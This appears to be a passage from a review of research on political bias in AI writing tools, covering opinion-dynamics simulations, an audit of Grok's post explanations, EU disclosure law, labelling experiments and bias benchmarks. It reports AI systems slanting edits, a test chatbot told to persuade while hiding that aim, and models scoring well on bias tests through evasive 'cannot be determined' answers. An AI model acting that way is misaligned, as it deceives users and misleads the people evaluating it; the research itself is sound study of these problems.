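Repeated editing brings people closer to the AI's neutral point, but their average position can never pass it, however stubborn they are.

The formula also requires everyone to be equally stubborn, the AI to edit every post, and each person to have the same total influence. The last condition holds for friends who influence each other equally, but not for celebrities and their followers.

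### Simulations with real networks

The researchers relaxed these conditions in computer simulations. They used the connections between real accounts on Twitter, Facebook and Google Plus but invented the users' opinions and stubbornness. The largest network had about 108,000 accounts. They replaced the simple edit with curves fitted to Gemma 3 12B's rewrites. In a typical run, the AI edited every post from a randomly chosen 60% of users and none from the rest, and opinions changed over 100 rounds.

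In one set of runs on the Twitter network, most users started against abortion. Without AI, the average opinion stayed against it. As more users had Gemma edit their posts, the average became more favourable to abortion. The change was larger when users were less stubborn, as the formula predicts. The effect was greatest when the population was almost evenly split and the AI favoured the smaller side.

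The long-run shift was at most 8.9 times the one-off shift, but this maximum is a poor guide to a typical population. In the simple formula, the multiplier cannot exceed (1 − λ)/λ, so it could reach 8.9 only if stubbornness were about 0.1 or less, with people giving about 90% or more of the weight to others. The fitted curves could behave differently from the formula, but the ratio can also be large because the one-off shift is tiny.

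The results also depend on how people's habits change. In further simulations, users became less likely to use AI as their opinions grew firmer. The average opinion then moved further in the AI's direction, although one might expect this change to protect opinionated users and reduce the effect. The average moved less far when users became less stubborn in response to disagreement, even though low stubbornness increases the effect in the basic model. The simple formula is therefore unreliable when stubbornness and AI use vary.

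### Real users and real influence

The simulations assume that people update their opinions by averaging in the numerical opinions assigned to one another's posts. Experiments with human groups have supported the original Friedkin-Johnsen rule, but nobody has tested the version with AI edits on people. The simulations also use the programs' scores as opinions. If a rewrite scores 0.97 instead of 0.70 because the AI removed a joke, readers' opinions may not shift by a similar amount.

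A "round" has no fixed length either, so the model cannot be used to predict whether a shift would take a week or ten years. People also hear about abortion from many sources that the AI does not edit. The very small effect in Kalla's eight-week field experiment is another reason for caution.

It is also unclear how many people use AI to edit their posts. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) describes a search of 837,989 ChatGPT conversations, about 544,000 of which had usable English text. Only 53, or roughly one in 10,000 of the English conversations, contained a request to alter an existing social media post. This count excludes edits made with a platform's own AI button and posts that a chatbot wrote from scratch.

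Those posts seem to be far more common. Pangram, which makes software for detecting AI text, classified 40% of long LinkedIn posts as fully AI-generated in a study cited in *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Tsirtsis's drafting test, in which models turned a sentence into a post, is closer to this kind of use and gave similar results to the editing test. But a person who asks for a post without supplying an opinion leaves even more of the content to the model.

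AI-written posts may also reach more people, an effect the network model doesn't include because it keeps each contact's influence fixed. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026) compared posts by the same LinkedIn users and found that those written or edited with AI received more comments and reactions. If the platform then shows such posts to more users, the AI's neutral point would carry more weight than in the simulations. However, people may use AI for the posts they care about most, which could attract more attention anyway.

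LinkedIn withdrew its post-improvement feature in July 2026 in response to complaints about low-quality AI posts, shortly after Tsirtsis and colleagues submitted their paper to a conference. Neither Quiroz-Gutierrez nor Engadget's *LinkedIn is testing a 'seems like AI slop' reporting tool* mentions political bias as a reason. The replacement only proofreads, and LinkedIn's product chief promises that it "does not change your voice". Abdulhai and colleagues' study of grammar edits gives reason to test that promise. Users can still paste a draft into any chatbot.

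### Grok's explanations of abortion posts

An explanation can affect how readers interpret a post without changing the post itself. To test X's "Explain this post" feature, Tsirtsis and colleagues selected 78 of the Twitter posts on abortion that were still online, half pro-choice and half pro-life, each from a different account. They sent the links to Grok 4.1 Fast with the instructions X had published for the feature, and let it search X and the web. They collected five answers per post, each with three short claims, for a total of 1,170 claims.

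Another model, GPT-5.4, then judged whether each claim supported abortion, opposed it or was neutral. The researchers guided it with 15 labelled examples, some of which only stated facts. One example, a comparison of the risks of dying from an abortion and from childbirth, was labelled as supporting abortion. Because a true claim could still count as taking a side, the audit measures Grok's selection of claims, not their accuracy.

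When a post was pro-choice, 35% of Grok's claims supported its position and 10% opposed it. When a post was pro-life, more than half supported its position and only 4% opposed it. The researchers defined the support bias as the difference between how often Grok backed posts on each side:

support bias = P(pro-life claim | pro-life post) − P(pro-choice claim | pro-choice post)

The estimate was 0.24, with a 95% range of 0.09 to 0.38, so Grok was about 24 percentage points more likely to back a pro-life post than a pro-choice one. A similar measure of how often Grok contradicted posts also favoured the pro-life side, but by only 4 points.

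The support bias could come from differences between the posts. If the pro-life posts made more claims that Grok could find material on, an even-handed explainer would also support them more. GPT-5.4 may also have judged the two sides' claims differently. The next test largely avoids both problems because it kept the posts and the judge the same and changed only the instructions.

X's template contains four guidelines on what makes a good explanation. The researchers removed one at a time and repeated the audit. The first guideline, which calls for directly relevant context, made Grok more neutral, and the fourth, which calls for scientific evidence, made it less so. The third calls for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary", but also includes an instruction to remain objective. Adding it to the other three increased pro-life claims and reduced pro-choice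 and neutral ones. It raised the support bias by 0.20, with a range of 0.11 to 0.28. Without it, neither bias was statistically significant.

This is good evidence that the line caused most of the bias on these posts, but it is less clear which words in it were responsible. *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation* (2026), a University of Oxford press release, attributes the bias to the request to challenge mainstream narratives. But the researchers removed the whole line, which also includes "based", a slang term of approval for blunt opinions that is popular on the online right. Removing one phrase at a time would show which ones matter.

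The posts date from 2016 and concern a single subject. No readers took part either, so it is unknown whether reading three claims beneath a post changes anyone's view of abortion. The bias differs from the left lean that a later version of Grok showed in the Washington Post's test. As with atheism, a chatbot's own answers would not have reliably predicted how a feature built on it behaves.

### Whether the platform intended it

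People who click "Explain this post" don't intend the pro-life bias, because they asked for context and cannot see the instructions sent with their request. It is harder to say whether X intended it. Someone at X chose to write the line in the instructions, but it mentions neither abortion nor a political side.

Other changes to Grok's instructions were more clearly meant to produce a particular answer, even if xAI itself did not want it. Fortune (2025) reports that in February 2025 Grok's system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had added it without asking anyone. According to VentureBeat, xAI said in May 2025 that another unauthorised change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

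Whoever wrote the "mainstream narratives" instruction may only have wanted a less conventional chatbot. Its political effect depends on which views the model treats as mainstream. If Grok treats the pro-choice position as standard in medicine and the press, challenging that position produces pro-life claims. On a subject where Grok treats the conservative view as standard, the same instruction might push its explanations to the left. Repeating the audit on several such subjects would show whether the instruction favours one political side or just opposes whatever Grok treats as the majority view.

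Intention also matters in law, since the EU's AI Act has stricter rules for systems intended to influence elections. But a company's intention can change. It may not foresee that a vague instruction will cause bias, but if it finds out and keeps the instruction, it has at least accepted the bias.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether X still uses the template that Tsirtsis and colleagues tested. After the incident in May 2025, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts. xAI later blamed a line in the chatbot's prompts for antisemitic output, but the programmer Simon Willison noticed that the line was missing from the published history, and he criticised the company for updating the public copy by hand. In September 2026, xAI's page on the code-sharing site GitHub gave 18 November 2025 as the date of the last update to the prompts. X may have kept the template, or it may have changed it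 without publishing the new version.

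## Labels, warnings and disclosure of bias

The simplest notices on AI products state only that a text comes from an AI. More informative ones warn that the AI may be biased, name the side it favours, or show the instructions it is following. European lawmakers have mostly chosen the simplest kind, but in recent experiments only the more specific notices reduced an AI's influence on opinions.

### What the EU requires

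Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies that offer chatbots to design them so that users learn by the start of the conversation that they are dealing with an AI. A company can omit the notice only if this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, or for some uses in law enforcement.

The European Commission (2026) interprets that exception narrowly in its non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*. The exception covers a coding assistant available only to professional developers, for example, but not a help-desk chatbot whose replies customers might take for a person's. One prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough, but a line in the terms of use or a general statement that a website uses AI is not. In riskier settings, such as health advice or chatbots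 for children, the Commission expects reminders.

Article 50 also covers published text. Anyone who uses AI professionally to generate or alter text that informs the public on matters of public interest must disclose that use. They are exempt if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. The reviewer must examine the substance and at least check the facts, so a spelling check is not enough. The exemption lapses if AI makes substantive changes after the editor has approved the text.

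The editorial exception offers little protection against unintended bias, because an accurate but slanted summary can pass a fact-check. An editor may then publish it without a label.

The guidelines have these consequences for some common uses of AI:

| Text | Notice the reader must get |
|---|---|
| Chatbot's answers about a candidate | That the user is talking to an AI |
| News summary a chatbot writes for one user | The same notice, but no label on the summary |
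| Autocomplete suggestions to a writer | None |
| Newspaper's AI summary, published without human review | That AI generated the text |
| The same summary after an editor has reviewed its substance | None |
| AI-written product description | None, unless it makes claims about, for example, health or safety |

Article 50 also requires companies to put machine-readable marks in AI-generated content so that software can detect it. Tools that only correct grammar or make minor stylistic changes are exempt, unless an edit affects the meaning, style or intent of a text. A rewrite that turns a post against gun control into one in favour would therefore need a mark, which would show that AI had altered the post but not in which direction.

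*EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, an alert from the law firm White & Case, reports that amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026. They gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks, but did not delay the notices that readers see. Companies can show they comply with the rules on marks and published text by following a voluntary code of practice from June 2026. According to CADE's *European Commission publishes guidance on AI Act transparency requirements*, the Commission and the European AI Board have recognised the code as suitable for this. Large companies that break the rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

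### Whether the law covers unintended bias

None of these notices has to mention bias. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that the biases they found in AI editing are problematic but still legal in the EU. They reach this conclusion by examining the rules that might have applied:

- Developers of general-purpose models must document how they test them, but it is unclear whether they must test for slanted edits.
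- Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", but a slanted edit is unlikely to qualify as one.
- Strict rules apply to AI systems intended to influence elections or voting, which is not the stated purpose of a tool that polishes posts.
- The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires the largest ones to assess risks to civic debate and elections, but judges might not count slanted edits that are neither false nor misleading.

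The argument is strongest for the election rule, which applies to systems according to their intended purpose and so excludes unintended bias almost by definition. Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest that the AI Act might apply if research showed that these tools influence opinions or votes, but such research would not show that anyone intended the influence.

They are less convincing on systemic risks. Recital 110 of the AI Act, which they quote in a footnote, lists "harmful bias and discrimination with risks to individuals, communities or societies" among those risks. This wording does not limit systemic risks to false or illegal content, and a consistent bias across millions of posts could plausibly be a risk to a society. However, a recital explains the purpose of a law and creates no duty by itself, and a regulator would have to show that the bias was harmful.

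The Digital Services Act may already require X and LinkedIn to examine their AI features for political bias. The European Commission says platforms must assess actual or foreseeable negative effects on democratic processes, civic discourse and elections, "including through disinformation". The word "including" implies that other causes count too, which could cover text that is accurate but slanted, and "foreseeable" suggests that a platform should not wait for proof of harm before it looks into a risk. However, the rule applies only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users, so it does not cover a writing assistant in an ordinary word processor.

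Even where this duty applies, a platform has to assess and reduce the risk but does not have to tell each reader which way a text leans. Tsirtsis and colleagues also doubt that the EU will enforce its rules, because large technology companies oppose them. They cite a report that all platforms have withdrawn from a commitment to help fund an independent body that would give researchers access to data. They wrongly describe the AI Act as not yet in force. It entered into force in August 2024, and Article 50 now applies.

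Their conclusion therefore holds for the information readers receive, but is more open to dispute for what the largest platforms must do internally. They also call for research on whether labels make readers more critical.

### Telling readers that an AI wrote the text

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans each read a message supporting one of four policies that few people hold firm views on, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o had written one message for each policy, so everyone assigned to the same policy read the same text. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told a third group nothing about the author.

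The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Compared with no label, the AI label did not significantly change this shift (estimated difference 0.11 points, 95% range −1.73 to 1.96). The data are therefore compatible with the label reducing the shift by up to about 1.7 points, just over a sixth of the average. The label also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

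Of the participants who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, so they had not simply overlooked or disbelieved it. The label also gave many of them new information, since only 31% of the group without a label thought an AI had written the message, while 39% thought a human had and the rest were unsure.

The one exception was that the AI label reduced the message's effect on older participants compared with the human label. This was the only significant result among the five characteristics that Gallegos and colleagues tested, including education and political party. It also provides little evidence about the effects of a law that requires AI labels, because human-written text would normally carry no label.

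Calling the AI an "expert" may have weakened the label's effect, because it gives readers a reason to trust the AI. The messages also relied on evidence and expert opinion, which may convince people regardless of who presents them. Gallegos and colleagues expect that a label could matter more for AI-written text that sounds personal.

### Telling readers what a chatbot is trying to do

A chatbot can respond to a user's doubts, so a label might work differently in a conversation than on a finished text. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested this with 1,500 British adults in the last week of July, just before Article 50 began to apply. They also tested a much more informative notice.

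Each participant rated one of 60 policies, exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot, and then rated the policy again. The researchers had chosen policies on which chatbots had been relatively persuasive in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. They presented the conversation as outreach from a campaign and instructed the chatbot, which ran on GPT-5.6 Terra, to argue for the policy with facts and evidence and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade.

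One group saw no notice. A second saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge for at least ten seconds, and then a banner throughout the conversation. The third group's card had the same badge and an intent disclosure. The disclosure said that the chatbot was instructed to change participants' opinion and conceal that aim, named the position it would argue for, and quoted the main part of its instructions. The chatbot was the same for everyone and had no information about which notice a person had seen.

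| Notice | Average shift toward the chatbot's position, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and intent disclosure | 6.3 points |

The AI label had practically no effect. The researchers had decided in advance to treat differences under 3.7 points as negligible, and the whole margin of error fell within that limit.

The label may have failed because participants already knew they were talking to an AI. In every group, 98% or 99% said that they had talked to an AI chatbot, and 29.5% of those who saw no label falsely remembered one. But this can't explain the earlier result, since most of the readers who saw no label in that study did not identify the author as an AI. Perhaps people see no reason to doubt an argument just because an AI made it.

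The intent disclosure reduced the shift by 6.8 points compared with the label alone (95% range 4.4 to 9.3, effect size d about 0.25). The estimated effect was a reduction for all 60 policies. Participants who saw the disclosure looked for more flaws in the chatbot's arguments, rated it about five points colder on a 100-point scale, and found the conversation more manipulative. They did not become significantly angrier, and they stayed engaged in the conversation, writing slightly more messages on average than the group without a notice (3.4 compared with 3.0).

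About half of the shift remained even though participants had read that the chatbot was meant to change their minds. Some of this may not be persuasion, because every group talked to the chatbot, but that does not affect the comparison between the groups. The disclosure may have affected what people reported as well as what they thought, because people who knew the chatbot was meant to change their opinion may have been reluctant to admit that it did.

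The experiment also can't show which part of the disclosure worked. Learning the chatbot's goal may have put people on guard, or they may have reacted mainly to learning that it was instructed to hide that goal. A chatbot without such instructions would have less to disclose.

Participants who saw the disclosure of a campaign's aims considered its methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr think this effect could weaken as people get used to such notices. Few campaigns are likely to disclose their intentions voluntarily, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that a campaign could also describe its aims falsely. They therefore want disclosures to be mandatory and open to audit. As a model, they suggest the EU's rules on political advertising, under which an advertisement must be labelled as political and name its sponsor.

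### Telling readers that a chatbot is against their party

A notice can also describe a chatbot's bias without mentioning any plan to persuade. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested such notices on 2,144 Americans who held at least one common economic belief that most academic economists reject, for example that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing or that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each participant discussed one such belief for three rounds with ChatGPT (GPT-4.1), which had instructions to persuade them of the economists' view while staying truthful.

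Before the conversation, participants saw one of four screens:

- a waiting screen without any message
- a general notice that AI can be biased despite efforts to correct it, and that it is a helpful tool, not a definitive source
- a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the party the participant opposed, so its answers might too
- the same warning, with a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, beside a politician from that party, and details of his donations or statements

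Without a message, the conversation reduced agreement with the mistaken belief by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The general notice made no measurable difference. The reduction was only 0.93 points after the lighter partisan warning and 0.86 after the stronger one, so the warnings weakened the correction by 23% (95% range 9% to 35%) and 28% (16% to 40%). These ranges overlap so much that the material about Altman may have added nothing.

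The stronger warning also reduced the share of people who gave up the belief altogether or switched to the economists' view, from 34.4% without a message to 22.1%.

Participants engaged with the chatbot despite the warning. Those who saw the stronger warning wrote more and argued more, and an analysis of the transcripts found little sign that they were more dismissive. But they were less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again, and trusted AI chatbots slightly less in general.

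The researchers told Democrats that ChatGPT's training data leaned right, and Republicans that the same data leaned left. The data cannot lean both ways overall, but the warning's effect did not differ significantly between the parties. A bias warning can therefore have an effect even if it is wrong. The warning also weakened the correction whether or not the participant's own party tends to hold the mistaken belief.

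### What a warning can cost

Because DiGiuseppe and Robison had told the chatbot to be truthful, their study measured a harm of the warning as well as its protection. After the warning, more people kept beliefs that most economists consider wrong. Some of the six topics involve political values as well as facts, and economists can be mistaken, but a warning could also lead people to keep a false belief about a vaccine when a chatbot corrects it.

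Whether a warning leaves readers better off depends on how much of the chatbot's influence comes from its slant. Suppose accurate information would move a reader's opinion by I points, the slant adds S points in the same direction, and a warning reduces the total by a share k. Without the warning, the reader ends up S points too far. With it, the remaining error is

|S − k(I + S)|

This is smaller than S only if

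S / (I + S) > k/2

If a warning removes 28% of a conversation's influence, it brings readers closer to where the information alone would have taken them only when slant accounts for more than 14% of that influence. In a hypothetical example, a conversation moves someone by 10 points, 9 from information and 1 from slant. The warning reduces the shift to 7.2 points, which is 1.8 points less than the information alone would have produced. Without the warning, the error would have been 1 point. If 6 points come from information and 4 from slant, the warning reduces the error from 4 points to 1.2.

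This calculation assumes that people discount the information in a text as much as its slant. Careful readers might reject only the slanted parts, but neither experiment tested whether a notice helps people do so. If it doesn't, warnings make more sense for a chatbot instructed to persuade than for one whose default output is slightly slanted.

Politicians can also issue such warnings. DiGiuseppe and Robison note that President Trump has frequently called AI "woke", while prominent Democrats have pointed to the biases it may pick up from human-written text. If accusations in the news work like the notices in the experiment, they could make partisans harder to correct, even when the accusations are false. But they could also make people less vulnerable to a chatbot that does mislead them.

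### When nobody intends to persuade

Disclosing the intent behind a text can warn readers of bias only if the bias was intended. A chatbot's default summary may be biased without anyone having planned it. The company could then truthfully state that it had not told the chatbot to favour any side, and this statement might even make readers less careful.

One alternative is to publish the system prompt. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested part of this idea, since their card quoted the chatbot's instructions. But those instructions explicitly told the chatbot to persuade people, and the card explained them in plain language. An ordinary system prompt may contain nothing about politics even when the chatbot is biased, because the bias can come entirely from training.

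Even when the prompt does cause a bias, people who read the prompt may not recognise the bias in it. A user who read the line about "mainstream narratives" in X's template for explaining posts could hardly have predicted the pro-life tilt that Tsirtsis and colleagues traced to it. Publishing a system prompt therefore mainly helps researchers and journalists, who can test it, and only if the published version is the one in use.

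Companies could also publish a model's measured leanings. DiGiuseppe and Robison cite a Reuters report from December 2025 that the United States would require companies to measure the political bias of AI they sell to the federal government. Buyers can compare such measurements in detail before choosing a product, but readers need a much shorter statement, which can easily mislead.

A useful notice of bias would have to be specific to the task and topic, such as "In tests, this tool made posts about gun control more supportive of it." It would also have to give the date of the test and the baseline. A general label such as "This model leans left" would poorly describe a model like Grok, whose lean varies by topic, or one whose edits go against its stated opinions.

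The partisan warnings in the American experiment come close to disclosing a leaning. The milder one described a supposed skew in the training data that the chatbot might "inadvertently" reflect. However, it did not report a measurement, and its content depended on the participant's party rather than on the model. The experiment therefore suggests that people react when told of a leaning, but not that an accurate notice would help them correct for it.

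The experiment also told participants only that the chatbot leaned against them, so it left out the half of a real notice's readers who would learn that the model leaned their way. If a company disclosed that its model leaned left, Democrats might trust it more and check it less. The notice could then increase the model's influence on Democrats while reducing its influence on Republicans.

A test of measured leanings would need two versions of a text, one slanted and one balanced. Some readers of each would see no notice, some an accurate description of the text's leaning, and some an inaccurate one. A good notice would reduce the effect of the slanted text without weakening the balanced one. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to compare the two reductions:

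selectivity = (effect of slanted text without notice − effect with notice) − (effect of balanced text without notice − effect with notice)

A positive result would mean the notice reduces the influence of slanted text more than that of balanced text, while a result near zero would mean the notice makes readers more sceptical of everything.

An AI tool could name the owners of the web pages it retrieves without estimating the model's own politics. For summaries and edits, it could show the original beside the new version and highlight changes in tone or claims. Readers could then judge the changes for themselves, although few may take the time. Neither approach would help when a model answers from its training data, because there is no single source to show.

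### Why warnings worked here but not for writing assistants

The warnings tested by Williams-Ceci and colleagues did not detectably protect people who wrote with a biased assistant. No experiment described here gave the same warning to writers and to chatbot users, so any explanation of the difference between the two groups is conjecture.

The size of the experiments may partly explain the difference. A 28% reduction in the writing assistant's effect would have been about 0.11 standard deviations, probably too small for the writing study to detect. Its warning could therefore have had about as much effect on writers as the partisan warning had on chatbot users. A reduction by half, like the one from the intent disclosure, would have been easier to detect.

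The content of the warnings may also matter. Telling people that an AI is biased gives them little guidance on what to reject, and the general notice in the American experiment also failed. The successful notices named a political side or a specific position. A warning that the chatbot opposes readers' own party may also make them want to defend that party, but this can't explain why the intent disclosure worked, because it named a policy position and not a party.

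People may also find it easier to resist a chatbot than an autocomplete suggestion. In a conversation, the argument clearly comes from someone else, and the user can object to it in the next message. In both chatbot experiments, people who saw an effective notice argued back more, either in their messages or in their thoughts. A writer who accepts a suggestion makes it part of their own essay, so arguing against it would mean arguing against their own text. Even a writer who rejects it may be too busy finishing the sentence to think of a counterargument.

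Timing seems a less likely explanation. The British participants saw a banner throughout the conversation, which might have kept them alert, but the Americans saw their warning only beforehand, as some of the writers did. To test whether the earlier warnings failed because of the act of writing or because of their wording, researchers could give writers and chatbot users the same arguments on the same issue, with either a general warning or one that names the side the AI favours. The act of writing would be the more likely reason if the specific warning protected only the chatbot users, and the wording would be more likely if it protected both groups.

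## Testing and training models to treat opposing sides alike

A warning leaves the text unchanged and relies on readers to correct for the bias. Developers can instead try to reduce the bias in the model, but they have to measure it first. Many measure it with paired prompts, which make the same request about two opposing sides.

Phan and colleagues give an example in which GPT-5.5 was asked to criticise Islam in one request and Christianity in the other. The model declined to write "a blanket attack on Islam or any religion". It still criticised blasphemy laws, theocratic governments and extremist movements, but added that many Muslims are secular or liberal. For Christianity, it listed ten kinds of harm, from cover-ups of abuse to resistance to science, and blamed most of them on the religion or its institutions. It added that some Christians are compassionate only after this list.

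Comparing the answers shows two separate problems. GPT-5.5 complied more readily with one request than with the other, and its answers attributed one religion's faults to extremists and governments but the other's to the religion itself.

### The companies' own tests

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes an automated test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, mostly from American politics. The prompts include requests for persuasive essays, stories, jokes and analyses of evidence. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded the answers. A pair counted as even-handed if both answers were helpful and similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score poorly.

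| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic tested its own models with a system prompt telling them to be even-handed, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without any system prompt. Anthropic also counted refusals, which ranged from almost none for Grok 4 to 9% for Llama 4.

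When GPT-5 graded a sample of the same pairs, it agreed with Claude 92% of the time, compared with 85% agreement among human graders in a similar exercise. High agreement between two models makes the scores repeatable, but both could miss the same biases. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed Llama 4 pairs that Claude failed because one answer merely called the issue complex or one side's case was clearly more persuasive. Part of Llama 4's low score therefore depends on how strictly the grader interprets "even-handed".

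A month earlier, OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) had introduced a different kind of test. It has about 500 questions, with five versions for each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal wording through neutral to emotionally charged conservative wording. On immigration, for instance, the neutral version is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the charged conservative version begins by saying that the country is being invaded. GPT-5 graded each answer for five faults:

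- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's view
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering only one side when the user had not asked for that
- refusing without a valid reason

Two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, had worst scores of 0.138 and 0.107 on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Neutral questions produced little or no bias, and charged liberal wording reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative wording did.

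OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most of those responses have nothing to do with politics, so the figure doesn't show how often political answers are biased. A small percentage can also be a large number of answers. If ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users each received ten answers a week, 0.01% would be 1.2 million answers a week.

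The article *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* argues that OpenAI's test is more about preventing validation than seeking truth, and notes that the company does not specify who wrote the questions. OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests can give different results. A chatbot that echoed angry liberals and angry conservatives equally would fail OpenAI's test, but could do well on Anthropic's main measure if it gave both equally thorough help.

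Most of the newer results come from Anthropic. In Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%. Three outside organisations were reviewing how the models handle political conversations at the time. Anthropic later reported that Claude Opus 5 did about as well as Opus 4.8 on a group of tests that includes bias. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated in October, refers to the 2025 test but gives no new scores.

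### Two scores that check each other

Phan and colleagues, at the Center for AI Safety and the University of California, Berkeley, designed a test to catch both of the problems in the religion example. The test, published in May 2026, has 50 pairs of subjects, such as Karl Marx and Adam Smith or Planned Parenthood and the NRA. They asked a model to explain how good, bad, right or wrong each subject is, and worded each request in five ways, from "Tell me how good" to "Argue that", for a total of 1,000 pairs of requests.

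GPT-5.5 judged the answers and produced two scores. For Sentiment Consistency, it read the two answers in each pair together and graded the difference in framing as no bias, slight bias or frequent bias. Its list of 38 techniques to look for included doubting only one side's claims, choosing harsher words for one side and hiding an awkward fact in the middle of a paragraph. For Helpfulness Consistency, it read each answer separately and graded it as unhelpful, partly helpful or helpful.

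A model can do well on either score without being fair. A model that hedges on every subject will have a consistent tone but be unhelpful. If it instead enthusiastically adopts whatever position a request suggests, it will be helpful, but its answers will slant whichever way the user chose.

The second score's name is misleading because the score averages helpfulness across the two sides rather than comparing them. A model that fully helped one side and never helped the other would score 50%, which a model could also get by partly helping both. The problem shrinks as the score approaches 100%, because a model can reach 100% only by fully helping both sides.

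Evasive answers have made models look less biased on other tests too. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* discusses a standard test of bias in question answering. Opus 4.8's bias score was close to zero, but accuracy on the answerable questions had fallen from 88% to 81% to 72% across recent versions. When Opus 4.8 got one of these questions wrong, its answer was almost always "cannot be determined".

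Phan and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they gave Claude Opus 4.7 Anthropic's public instructions on even-handedness. Its score for tone rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but its score for help fell from 64.3% to 52.4%, which left the average almost unchanged. A system prompt can add a slant, as X's template for Grok did, but removing one this way seems harder. Instructions to be unbiased also had mixed results in summaries.

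### Rewarding balance and help together

The team therefore changed the model itself, training Qwen3-14B, a small open model from Alibaba, with a method they call Political Consistency Training. The method uses reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to write the kinds that received higher rewards.

The topics came from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues, narrowed to about 500 with a clear left and right side. Half of the 1,000 training prompts were requests to praise or criticize a position or person on one side. For these, the reward depended only on helpfulness and ran from −4 for a refusal to +2 for a direct, thoughtful answer.

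The other half simply said "Tell me about" a topic. For each of these, Gemini 3.1 Pro had written two sample answers in advance, one with a subtle left-wing slant and one with a subtle right-wing slant. During training, Gemini placed each of Qwen's answers on a scale from 1 (like the left-wing sample) to 5 (like the right-wing sample), with 3 as the balanced midpoint. It also rated the answer's helpfulness from 0 to 2. The training program converted both ratings into points and multiplied them:

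reward = balance points × help points

An answer at the midpoint gets 4 balance points, one step away gets 2, and either extreme gets 1. A useless answer gets 0 help points, an evasive one 1 and a helpful one 3. The possible rewards include these:

| Answer | Balance points | Help points | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced and helpful | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Slightly slanted but helpful | 2 | 3 | 6 |
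| Balanced but evasive | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Strongly slanted but helpful | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Balanced but useless | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying the points matters most in the last row, where it gives a useless answer at the midpoint a score of zero. If the program had added the points instead, that answer would have scored 4, the same as a helpful but strongly slanted one. An evasive answer scores only a third of the maximum, but that is still slightly more than a strongly slanted answer scores. These prompts alone could therefore leave the model with some incentive to hedge on topics where it struggles to be balanced. The prompts that reward only helpfulness work against that incentive.

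### How much the training changed

Training raised Qwen's score for consistent tone from 20.9% to 61.5% and its score for consistent help from 51.6% to 95.1%. Both final scores were higher than those of every leading model in the comparison:

| Model | Consistent tone | Consistent help |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
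| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31.1% | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |

The paper does not state the numerical values of its three grades for tone. If they are 0, 50 and 100, the trained model's average pair falls between "slight bias" and "no bias", while the average pair from each leading model falls between "slight" and "frequent".

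Newer models did not consistently score better than older ones. The average of the two scores fell from 64.7% for GPT-5 to 57.2% for GPT-5.5, and from 67.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 48.4% for Grok 4.3. Scores also depended heavily on how the request was worded. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 71.0% for tone when told to argue a position and 18.0% when told to say how good or bad something is. The trained Qwen stayed between 52.2% and 67.2% across all five wordings.

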